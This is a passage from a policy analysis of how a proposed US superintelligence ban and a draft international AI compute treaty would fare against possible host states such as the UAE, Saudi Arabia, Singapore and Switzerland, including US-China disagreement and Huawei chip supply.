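The United States might restrict AI before any agreement exists. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency sets rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

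The bill is much less specific about development abroad. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The summary does not list penalties for a foreign host or mention Americans who join a developer overseas. A president would have to decide how hard to press the UAE or Switzerland, if at all.

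Sanders's earlier bill on data centres, from March 2026, would go further by restricting exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Like Belfield's plan, it would make access to chips depend on a country's own rules. All four states would probably fail that test today, since none of them limits the size of a training run. But an American law could not stop China from supplying a state that America had cut off.

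### If Washington and Beijing disagree

Parts of the Scher draft would still work during a quarrel between the United States and China. Chip sales to non-parties need approval, and either power can veto the technical body's decisions, so China could block an exemption for an American partner. Either could also impose its own sanctions or take protective action. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so a disagreement would block inspections of suspicious sites, formal findings of violations, and any lasting change to the limits. If one of the two secretly supplied a haven, the other could not get the council to condemn it.

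Something like this happened with nuclear trade. While the United States was winning an exemption for India, China kept supplying reactors to Pakistan, India's rival, and argued that an older deal allowed it. Each power accommodated its own partner, which weakened the rule against trading with outsiders.

The two powers have different kinds of influence over the four states.

| | What the United States holds | What China holds | What the state holds |
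|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Chips, air defence, cloud companies | Its largest non-oil trade relationship | Investment funds, Al Dhafra Air Base |
| Saudi Arabia | Chips, arms, air defence | Its largest oil customer, missile sales | Oil output, investment funds, bases |
| Singapore | Chips, equipment, foreign investment | Its largest goods trade relationship | Chip factories, naval facilities |
| Switzerland | Tariffs, chips, its largest export market | A growing export market | Chip-equipment suppliers, diplomatic services |

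The Gulf states' assets give them the most leverage over a government that needs those assets immediately. In October 2022, Saudi Arabia and its partners cut oil production despite American objections. President Biden promised consequences, but little followed. Switzerland has narrower leverage through the Swiss company VAT, the leading maker of the vacuum valves that chip factories use. Withholding the valves would delay chipmakers but would also damage one of Switzerland's best exporters.

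Potential hosts have played the United States and China against each other before. In the 1980s Saudi Arabia could not get the missiles it wanted from the United States, so it secretly bought longer-range ones from China. When the deal came to light in 1988, Washington pressed Saudi Arabia to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined that year but kept the missiles. In 2021 the United States tied a sale of F-35 fighter jets to limits on Huawei's role in the UAE's phone network. The UAE suspended the talks and kept Huawei in the network.

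The UAE later gave way over AI chips because it had no good Chinese alternative, but Huawei's chips could become one. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, each roughly 80% as fast as an H100. A little under a fifth of them would match a batch of 35,000 GB300s. Chinese companies want those chips for themselves, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules. But a haven would need only about 370 of them, running at 40% of full speed, to pass the Scher draft's cap in 100 days.

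Chinese supply would be especially dangerous to an agreement that China had not joined. If China had joined, the host would lose its second supplier, but it could still try to exploit mistrust between China and the United States. It might tell Washington that Beijing was ready to protect it, and tell Beijing that Washington was. The two governments could check such claims through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, if they were willing to tell each other what they had offered the host.
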